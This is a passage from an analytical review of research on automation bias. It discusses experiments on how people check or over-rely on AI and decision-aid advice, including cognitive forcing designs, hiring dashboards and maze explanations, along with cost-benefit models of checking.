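On a simple miser view, people either save effort and follow the cue or make the effort and avoid its influence. In the heuristic-systematic model, heuristic and systematic thinking can happen together, and the cue can influence the systematic thinking.

Chaiken and Maheswaran tested this in 1994 with an imaginary telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favourable description attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine of product tests, or to a Kmart sales pamphlet. Its arguments were strong, weak or a mixture that could be taken either way. The researchers told some participants that their opinions would count heavily and that the machine would be sold in their area, and told the rest that individual opinions didn't matter and that it would be sold elsewhere.

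The participants with nothing at stake relied on the source and ignored the arguments. Those with something at stake relied on the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak, although a source that pointed the same way had some additional effect. When the arguments were mixed, these participants thought about them carefully but still sided with the source. Believing that the description came from *Consumer Reports* made their thoughts about the machine more favourable.

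This matters for automation bias because people often check an aid against ambiguous evidence. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiments were estimating the share of tumour cells in an image, which leaves plenty of room for an AI's figure to influence what they see. Asking them to look harder might not help. The same idea explains the Berlin students less well, because those who followed the aid after opening every reading had seen unambiguous numbers.

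Motivated people seem to be choosier about cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 study by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80% of the fellow students in a poll supported or opposed a new exam. A poll of 1,000 students swayed those the exam would affect more than a poll of ten did, but the two polls swayed the other students equally. If Dzindolet's students didn't care much about finding soldiers in photographs, this could explain why they treated a detector that was right 60% of the time much like one that was right 90% of the time.

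Chaiken's model also includes motives for thinking other than accuracy, such as defending an opinion one is committed to or getting along with somebody. In a 1996 experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who were thinking about getting along with a discussion partner put in as much effort, judging by their number of relevant thoughts, as those who were thinking about accuracy, but their opinions ended up much closer to the partner's. The wish to defend one's own position might also account for the students who gave up money to be paid for their own answers instead of the detector's.

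Chaiken and Ledgerwood present the mixing of the two kinds of thinking as an advantage over Petty and Cacioppo's model, whose routes they describe as mutually exclusive. That description is a little unfair to the 1986 version, in which cues become relatively more or less important along a continuum and one of the seven postulates is about biased elaboration. The two models agree on most of what matters for automation bias.

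### Ten applicants and three mistakes

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) used the elaboration likelihood model to design an experiment on hiring. Their 93 participants were mostly psychology students at the University of Graz in Austria, with an average age of 23, and ten had some experience of personnel work. Each imagined being a recruiter and chose five of ten applicants, first for head of a marketing department and then for branch manager of a social services facility. They had up to ten minutes for each choice.

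A dashboard rated the applicants on its front page. Each applicant then had an overview page, followed by three detail pages on education, abilities and personality, and finally a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only on the overview and detail pages.

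The control group received a basic description of the dashboard. A second group was also warned that similar systems make errors. A third group was reminded that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be judged by a machine alone. Participants in this group were also reminded that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Half of each group saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Software recorded how long participants spent at each level, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited.

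| Average per participant | Control | Warned of errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing job: seconds on overview pages | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Marketing job: visits to detail pages | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Marketing job: seconds on chatbot transcripts | 27 | 36 | 24 |
| Marketing job: correct choices out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Branch job: seconds on overview pages | 285 | 244 | 269 |
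| Branch job: visits to detail pages | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Branch job: seconds on chatbot transcripts | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Branch job: correct choices out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Kupfer and colleagues conclude that the warning increased checking and the reminder did not. For the marketing job, the warned group visited significantly more detail pages than the control group. For the branch job, it spent significantly more time on the transcripts, clicked on them significantly more often and visited significantly more of them. These are four significant differences out of 18 comparisons, and three of them are in closely related measures.

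Kupfer and colleagues also write that the warned group tended to score higher on every measure at every level, but their own figures contradict this. For the marketing job, warned participants spent about half as long on the overview pages as the control group. Adding up all the time behind the front page gives

control group: 234 + 48 + 27 ≈ 310 seconds

warned group: 121 + 74 + 36 ≈ 231 seconds

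where the middle figure is the time on the detail pages. For the branch job, the totals were nearly equal, at 344 and 337 seconds. The warning seems to have sent people to different pages without making them spend longer overall. (Time did not differ significantly between the groups for the marketing job.)

The warned group also did not choose significantly better applicants. One reason is that the task was easy, since every group got more than four out of five right. Another is that the extra checking for the branch job was in the transcripts, where participants could not have found any of the planted mistakes. The warned participants still rated their decisions higher than the control group did, 4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale. Half the questions behind that score asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked,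 so the score partly measures how thorough they felt.

Across all participants, those who visited more detail pages made better choices, with correlations of .49 and .34 for the two jobs. This is decent evidence that checking was useful here, though careful people may also be better at choosing. It doesn't show automation bias in the sense of accepting the dashboard's mistakes, and the study had no group that chose applicants without ratings. Kupfer and colleagues treat less checking as more bias, so a participant who read little and chose well counts as biased on their measure.

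The display made little difference. People who saw a single score left the front page sooner, as expected, since it had less to read, but they checked about as much afterwards and chose equally well.

### Whether the model predicted this

Only one of the model's two predictions seems to have held. Petty and Cacioppo list personal responsibility among the things that motivate people to think, and Kupfer and colleagues predicted that the reminder would increase checking. It didn't, even though accountability had reduced errors in some of Skitka's student experiments.

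Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility helps when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the result. This fits their own experiment badly, because the reminder told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more plausibly, that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little. The same may have been true of the airline pilots.

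The sufficiency principle offers a neater explanation. A warning lowers people's confidence in the ratings, while a reminder of responsibility raises the level of confidence they want. Either could lead to checking, but a mild reminder might leave the desired level below the confidence participants already had, as with the recruiter who went from wanting 90% to wanting 94%. But the principle could have explained the opposite result equally well, with the reminder succeeding and the warning failing. Since nobody measured how sure participants were or wanted to be, the explanation can't count as a success for the theory.

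The reminder may also have had an effect that the experiment did not detect. The experiment compared 32 people with 28, and a comparison of that size would have detected a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in one of the measures only about one time in three.

Participants in the reminder group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt legally responsible. Kupfer and colleagues see this as a sign that participants had taken in the reminder. But the question combines whether people checked with why they did, and the logs show that this group checked about as much as the control group. The participants may have been repeating the reason they had just read.

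The successful warning is also hard to interpret. Only the warned group learned that artificial intelligence had produced the ratings, and their instructions told them to verify the ratings "by checking all relevant information", whereas the reminder told people that they had to verify them but not how. The warned participants could therefore have checked more pages because they trusted the ratings less, because they were wary of AI, or because they were following instructions. Skitka's students had responded similarly, in that an order to check did little for them and an explanation of the errors did more. In both experiments, people apparently needed something more specific than a duty to check, which suggests that a lack of motivation was not the whole problem.

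### Agreeing with an expert system

Unlike Kupfer and colleagues, Dijkstra (1999) asked participants how hard they had worked. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* applied the elaboration likelihood model to expert systems, which are programs that apply stored rules to a case and recommend a conclusion. The advice was wrong, but 36 of the 71 participants agreed with it every time, while the other 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, did worse on questions about what they had read, and rated the cases as easier. Dijkstra concludes that they hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system.

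The recall questions make this better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because people can't recall information they never took in. As in the e-prescribing experiment, those who missed the mistakes reported lower load, which counts against overload as the cause.

The same doubt about cause and effect applies, because noticing a mistake may itself make a case feel harder. It may also make the details more memorable, so the recall questions don't remove the doubt. Some of the 36 may have read the advice with ordinary care and found nothing wrong with it.

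An experiment from the year before suggests another explanation for the same results. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. If the source and look of the advice can make a problem seem easy, people may trust the system first and then see little need for effort. A belief about computers would then explain much of the effort-saving.

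The participants in Skitka's scenarios showed no general preference for computers over gauges, but they knew exactly how often each source was right. People may fall back on the rule that "computers are objective" when they have nothing better to go on, much as Chaiken's uninvolved students fell back on how much they liked the administrator.

### Good reasons, bad reasons and people who care

Both theories suggest a better test than comparing people who agreed with the AI to those who didn't. An experimenter would vary the quality of the AI's reasons and, separately, how much the decision matters to the person. If people accept advice to save effort, good reasons should persuade them more than bad ones only when the decision matters to them.

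Psychologists have run this test with human sources. In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, summarised in Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion*, the source was either a Princeton professor or a high school student. Strong arguments persuaded motivated students more than weak arguments did, whatever the source. Unmotivated students responded to the professor's status, not to the strength of the arguments.

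The dashboard experiment contains only half of this test for AI advice. It tried to make some participants feel more responsible, but it gave everyone ratings of the same quality. A complete test could have the dashboard recommend an unsuitable applicant to everyone and give half of the participants reasons with an obvious flaw, such as praise for a degree in a different subject from the one the job requires. If the flaw put off uninvolved participants too, they must have been reading the reasons, which would be evidence against the low-motivation version. If it put off nobody, a separate group could grade the reasons without making a decision, to check whether people can see the flaw at all. If that group also missed it, the problem would be a lack of ability, and extra motivation would not help.

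"Good reasons" is an ambiguous phrase in this research. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that bears on what a particular person regards as the merits of a case, so a strong argument need not be true. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) analysed the strong and weak arguments in their materials because of this problem. With AI, the difference between a strong argument and a true one is large, because a chatbot can give fluent and convincing reasons for a wrong answer. Involved people who read such reasons carefully, without checking them against anything else, might accept the answer more often than people who barely looked. An experimenter who varied only how convincing the reasons were could mistake this for a success of careful thinking, so the experiment also needs reasons that are convincing and false.

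## Interfaces that make people think, and who benefits

People can ignore warnings and reminders. Designers can also build in a step, called a cognitive forcing function, that makes users pause to think before they see an AI's advice or before they can act on it. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

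In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people think about AI advice. In earlier experiments, explanations had mostly failed to help people notice when an AI was wrong, though many designers had expected them to. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely read each explanation critically and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which improves just because an explanation is present. If so, a better explanation won't help much until something makes people read it critically.

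### Taking the carbohydrates off the plate

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. People could catch this by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of ingredients. For example, if there was rice on the plate but not on the list, the advice was probably wrong.

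In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation but held it back:

- *On demand:* participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Update:* participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- *Wait:* participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

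Another version had no AI. The analysis covered 199 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each used two designs, answering 12 scored questions per design. They earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches got another $3.

Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants a four-item need-for-cognition questionnaire and divided them at the median score. These are the choices people made about which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

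| | Right ingredient | The AI's ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ordinary designs | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Everyone, forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| High need for cognition, ordinary | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| High need for cognition, forcing | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Low need for cognition, ordinary | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Low need for cognition, forcing | 26% | 37% | 39% |

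The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. This was a substantial improvement, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice, since people without AI found the right ingredient on these questions 49% of the time. The share of participants who took the AI's whole suggestion, both what to remove and what to add, fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

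Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, their approximate accuracy when it was right must have been

ordinary designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%.

Forcing therefore raised people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If those figures held for a better AI that erred less than about one time in five, forcing would make people less accurate overall. It would also slow them down. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out that following a correct recommendation saves valuable time when people are in a hurry.

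### Did the pause make people think harder?

Buçinca and colleagues interpret the result with dual-process theory. People using the ordinary designs had the same explanations and still missed the mistakes, so the problem was apparently how they used the information. On this account, people accept the suggestion using System 1 because that is easy, and a forced step interrupts this and engages System 2. The premise that people dislike mental effort has good support. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. But evidence that people dislike effort does not establish that they accept bad advice to avoid it.

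The results are some evidence that people distinguished good advice from bad. Suppose forcing had only led people to ignore the AI on a random share of questions. To find the right ingredient 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of questions. Unaided people scored about 40% on the questions where the AI was right, so ignoring it that often would have cut accuracy there from 72% to about 57%. The actual figure was 67%, so people were more likely to ignore bad advice than good advice.

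But they could have managed this without examining any explanation. With the on-demand design, someone who recognises the rice can answer without clicking, and someone who is unsure can ask for help. That is a sensible way to use an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to scrutinise the AI's recommendations more closely.

Participants' difficulty ratings also fit the theory poorly. If forcing made them think harder, they should have found the task harder, but on a five-point scale they rated it 2.84 with the forcing designs and 2.86 with the ordinary ones. Without AI, they rated it 3.66. In defence of the theory, people may put in more effort without calling a task difficult, and those who gave higher difficulty ratings did tend to find the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong.

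The forcing designs changed several things besides effort. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) identifies initially withholding the recommendation as the common feature of cognitive forcing. In the food task, this left people looking at the photograph, where they could find the ingredient the AI had missed. With the ordinary designs, the AI's list was visible from the start and may have drawn their attention to the wrong food. The update design also made people commit to an answer, and Dzindolet's students had shown how attached people can be to answers they have already given. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't separate the effects of delay, commitment and having to ask.

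A forced step, such as having to click for a suggestion, could even reduce overreliance because people want to save effort. Clicking and then weighing the suggestion is work, and users can skip both. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found something similar in an experiment on personal finance decisions. Their AI advised some participants every time and others only some of the time. Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice they received when it came only some of the time, apparently because weighing every recommendation was a burden. Mental effort led these people to accept less advice, much as Wohleber suggested for tired drone operators. An effort-saving explanation of automation bias therefore has to specify when accepting advice is less work than ignoring it.

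### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, but their evidence for a difference is weak. A difference would make sense if forcing gives people an opportunity to think and only some of them take it. On the full decision, when the AI was wrong, high scorers improved significantly, from 2% correct to 11%, while low scorers' improvement from 3% to about 7% was not significant. This doesn't establish that the two gains differ, and they report no test of the difference. Going by their standard errors, a gap of this size would occur by chance roughly one time in five. On the choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved significantly, by 21 and 17 points.

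With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those who don't. The low-motivation version of the effort-saving account predicts the reverse. People who don't enjoy thinking more often picked a third ingredient, which was also wrong, and the two groups found the right one equally rarely, so those who enjoy thinking probably weren't lazier. A participant who clicks at random will seldom land on the AI's choice, so a low overreliance rate can reflect carelessness rather than independent judgment.

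The high scorers were also better at the task overall. Across the ordinary and forcing designs combined, they got 44% of full decisions right, compared with 23% for low scorers. They may have known more about food or read the screen more carefully, so any extra gain from forcing could reflect ability as much as willingness to think.

Need for cognition may also overlap with distrust. High scorers trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89 out of 5), while low scorers trusted both equally (3.93). High scorers may have caught more errors because they had become wary of the AI, or catching errors may have made them wary. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The less they trusted the AI, the more often they reported using the underlying evidence (a correlation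 of −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust is a reason to check whether or not someone enjoys thinking.

The trait may also partly depend on AI use. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students and found that those who trusted and routinely used generative AI reported less reflection and less need to understand their coursework. Choudhuri and colleagues think routine use weakens these habits. If so, a low score could partly result from relying on AI. But a survey at a single point in time can't rule out that students who were less keen on thinking took to AI more readily.

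High scorers, who supposedly benefited most from the forcing designs, were also the ones who liked them less than the ordinary designs (3.44 against 3.75). Buçinca and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. That claim is a little too strong, because among all participants the only significant difference in ratings between the two kinds of design was that people found the forcing designs more complex. Their other evidence is that people who liked and trusted a design tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but this could simply mean that trusting people follow bad advice whichever design they use.

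### Need for cognition in later experiments

Later studies of need for cognition have had mixed results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications, most of them with an AI's prediction and some also with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants earned an extra 12 pence for each correct decision. Cau and Spano expected people who scored high on need for cognition to be more accurate with explanations, but found no significant difference in accuracy (p = .78) or in how hard people found the task (p = .47). They also expected low scorers to pay more attention to the AI's prediction than to its explanation, but both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last.

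This null result is fairly informative because its margin of error largely rules out a difference in accuracy of more than five or six percentage points. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition matters less as tasks become more complex. Their participants also had almost no experience of assessing loans, so willingness to think may not have helped them much. But accuracy was measured across cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so participants with a high need for cognition could have rejected more correct and more incorrect advice without becoming more accurate.

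The earlier studies that Cau and Spano review also had mixed results. In a 2019 study of music recommendations, explanations raised confidence among people with a low need for cognition and lowered it among people with a high need, but a 2020 follow-up by the same group found no such effect. A 2022 nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina gave people an explanation without a recommendation, so they had to reach the conclusion themselves. People with a high need for cognition learned more from this than people with a low need did. The maze experiments in the next section found that need for cognition had no effect on a hard task.

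In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report the clearest positive result, that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion by an adviser. But the AI advisers in these experiments argued for right answers as well as wrong ones, so this resistance could reflect stubbornness rather than better judgment. The result would support the low-motivation version only if high scorers were better at telling right advice from wrong.

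Need for cognition doesn't seem to determine who uses AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), it did not significantly predict whether people used AI on a task (p = .50), whereas a favourable attitude to AI did. Choosing to use AI is a different decision from accepting its answer, but if automation bias came from low motivation to think, people who dislike thinking would probably do more of both.

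### Half an explanation, and questions about a plan

Some later forcing functions show people the AI's answer immediately, so a delay can't explain their effects. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and another 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. People may have worked out the missing part, as de Jong and colleagues intended, or an incomplete explanation may have made the AI look less competent.

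Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing to a newer kind of AI output, the plan of steps that many AI tools present before producing a long piece of writing. In an experiment published in January 2026, 214 people reviewed such plans, and the drafts based on them, for five tasks such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

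Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was for use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Since all the groups had seen the plan and draft and given a first opinion, the experiment comes closer than the food task to isolating the effect of the question itself. (Ghosh and colleagues describe the 2021 study as having asked people why the AI might be wrong, but none of its designs did so.)

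Ghosh and colleagues found the lowest rate of overreliance with the question about assumptions and the highest with the what-if question. The only significant difference was between these two, and neither differed significantly from clicking "Proceed". They nevertheless conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

A further analysis, which adjusts for the task and for people's traits, appears to contradict the conclusion. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question. The most likely explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so these are rates of *wrong* judgments. This would also explain why the same analysis shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. If the coding was reversed, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of a wrong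 judgment compared with no question, although the paper's corrected comparison of those two groups is not significant.

Reversing the coding also changes the result for need for cognition. In the analysis, a higher score is associated with slightly better judgment, just short of significance (p = .07), so the true association would be with slightly worse judgment. Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the questions depended on people's traits, which the 2021 study did not do. Allowing for this did not significantly improve the analysis (p = .27), so the study provides no good evidence that forcing favours people who enjoy thinking.

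As in the food task, forcing did not make the work feel significantly more demanding. Interviews with another 12 people suggest that it redirected their attention instead. Some had concentrated on the draft and skipped the plan, and the questions sent them back to steps and source documents they had not examined. This could improve their judgment even if they thought no harder, because they were now looking at the part that contained the error.

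Another way to induce more thinking is to make the answer matter more. In the second experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points without extra stakes and by 16.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant (p = .576). AI advice also raised confidence by 46 points without extra stakes but by only 36 with them, so higher stakes apparently made people less sure of their answers without making them more accurate. Higher stakes give people a reason to look for a mistake but don't show them where it might be. In contrast, hiding the AI's suggestion leaves them with the photograph, and a question about assumptions directs them to a particular step of the plan.

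## Maze puzzles and the cost of checking

Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely it is to find a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do. Suppose an aid is right with probability p, a check catches an error with probability d, an uncaught error costs L, and the check itself costs c in time and effort. On the cost-benefit version of the effort-saving explanation, people check when

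(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Take p = 0.94, the reliability of the aid in Skitka's flight task, with d = 0.9 and L = $10. A check is then worth

0.06 × 0.9 × $10 = $0.54,

so it pays if it costs less than 54 cents. Someone who values their time at $15 an hour should be willing to spend about two minutes on it.

If the aid's reliability rises to 99%, the same check is worth only 9 cents, or about 22 seconds of that person's time. So if a check takes a minute, they should always check the less reliable aid and never check the 99% reliable one. They will then accept every wrong answer from the more reliable aid, and a researcher will record overreliance of 100%. But this is not bias, because a minute of their time is worth more than the 9 cents they would gain by checking.

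The formula leaves out the risk of rejecting good advice. If people who check correct output reject it 5% of the time, and each such error also costs $10, checking loses them 0.94 × 0.05 × $10 = 47 cents on average. The value of a check then falls to only 7 cents. People with a reliable aid and shaky judgment may do best to accept its output without checking.

The formula also suggests why Skitka's students watched the gauges less when they had an aid. With the aid, a glance was useful only for events the aid missed, which the students estimated at about 19%, so it was worth about a fifth as much as a glance without the aid. Glancing would still have been worthwhile unless the effort outweighed a fifth of the benefit of catching an event.

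### How long to keep looking

People also decide how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI's draft for an error. In one example, an error that is present takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, while an error that slips through costs someone 600 minutes later. Finding it therefore saves 590 minutes, and each minute of searching has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there. Another minute pays as long as the chance that the draft still contains an error is above

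5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%.

The worker should stop checking at that point however accurate the AI is. Reaching it takes about 12 minutes if the AI makes an error in 10% of drafts, and about four minutes if it makes an error in 2%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts sent out with errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when the worker should stop checking altogether.

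The usual measures of overreliance count only *wrong* outputs, so they make the same sensible worker look five times as overreliant with the better AI. The worker lets through 0.85 of every 10 faulty drafts (8.5%) with the worse AI and 0.85 of every 2 (42%) with the better one.

Some models of good monitoring take the automation's reliability into account, but according to *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task is the same however reliable the automation is. By that standard, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently. So whether a researcher calls reduced monitoring a bias can depend on their model of good monitoring.

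Finding out how often the aid makes errors is also hard. In Lijo's example, a worker who wanted to be 95% sure that the AI's error rate was below 0.85% would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Simon thought people generally lack this kind of information.

### Effort as a cost

The formula treats effort as a drawback like any other. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested this by having 43 people choose 500 times between two on-screen decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number, and people judged either whether it was below five or whether it was even, depending on its colour. Switching between the two judgments takes effort, and the colour changed from one card to the next 10% of the time in one deck and 90% in the other.

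People chose the easier deck 68% of the time. They believed the session would last an hour regardless, so they weren't trying to leave early. Avoiding errors doesn't fully explain the preference, since the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 who had noticed no difference between the decks favoured it. In another of the experiments, people chose between two sets of subtraction problems, and 73% of the time they picked the set that didn't require carrying a digit.

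The preference for the easier option is fairly robust but not strong. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that about 800 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity. However, Kool and colleagues found in a sample of 19 that those slowed most by switching also avoided it most. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people offered two similar levels of difficulty were largely indifferent, and some preferred the harder one.

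People also gave up nothing by avoiding the harder deck. Effort-saving can explain automation bias only if people are willing to give up some accuracy to save effort. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used computer simulations to measure this trade-off. They broke decision rules into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the steps as effort. The most thorough rule scores every option on every attribute, weights the scores by importance and adds them up. A much simpler rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute. When some attributes mattered much more than others, the simple rule achieved about 90% of the thorough rule's improvement over random choice, with about 40% of the effort.

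With a tight limit on the number of steps, some shortcuts became more accurate than the thorough rule, which could not cover every option within the limit. Payne and colleagues then tracked what people looked at as they made similar choices, and found that people adapted well to time pressure and to the kind of problem. Somebody in a hurry may therefore take a shortcut to be accurate, so taking one is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

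Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, had people think aloud while choosing among options, with or without a computer aid that took over some of the processing. Those with the aid used no more information than those without. They seemed to work less rather than analyze further, although designers of early decision aids had assumed that people would use the saved effort to make better decisions.

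In an earlier thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids* (1988), Todd changed a decision aid so that it gave more help with a thorough strategy and less with one that quickly eliminates options. There was some evidence that people would adopt the thorough strategy once it was easy enough, which suggests that people will check more if checking takes less work. But *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice* (2000) disputes that saving effort is enough to change people's strategies, and argues for considering the quality of the decision too. These experiments show how people use spare effort, but they don't test whether people accept bad advice, because the aids helped people process information without recommending an answer.

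### Four exits and a wall

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) applied the cost-benefit idea to AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suspected that explanations had rarely reduced overreliance because checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

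They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the path without solving the maze.

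The first study had 340 participants and used easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. The second compared the highlighted path with written directions (such as "left, up, right, up") that people had to trace through the maze themselves. It added 170 new participants to the 170 who had seen the highlighted path in the first study. The fourth study gave 114 people hard mazes and paid them 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

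Vasconcelos and colleagues report estimates on a scale that must be log odds, since some are far too large to be differences between percentages. Converted into ratios of odds, they are:

| Comparison | Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, against highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 times as high | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation, against highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8.0 |
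| No explanation, against highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 times | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 times | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| 1-cent bonus, against 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 4.3 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 is large. If half the people without an explanation accepted a wrong answer, only about 15% of those with an explanation would.

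The highlighted path clearly helped with hard mazes, and the fourth study replicated this. The evidence that it helps more with hard mazes than with easy ones is much weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval runs from a fivefold increase in the odds to a ninefold reduction. They chose easy mazes that everyone in a pretest solved, so there was probably little overreliance to reduce. Going by the intervals, a difference in effect as large as the one between the medium and hard mazes would occur by chance nearly three times in ten.

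The comparison with written directions is better evidence about the cost of checking, because both explanations gave the same path. Written directions were no better than no explanation. But tracing them through a maze is harder in every way than following a coloured line, so all three versions of the effort-saving explanation predict this result. People may also have lost their place and missed the wall, in which case the written directions both raised the cost of looking for an error (c) and lowered the chance of catching one (d).

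In the third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes very obvious. For 15 new participants, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. They had learned during training whether their answers were right, so they could have worked out that blue meant the AI was wrong, which left them almost nothing to check. Still, at least in a task like this, people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong, so any tendency to defer to machines as such must have been weak.

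### Fifty cents a maze

Paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance, which counts against the limited-capacity version but fits both the low-motivation and the cost-benefit versions.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much checking the bonus should have bought. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a check that catches nine errors in ten, a check is worth

0.2 × 0.9 × 50 cents = 9 cents

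0.2 × 0.9 × 1 cent = 0.18 cents.

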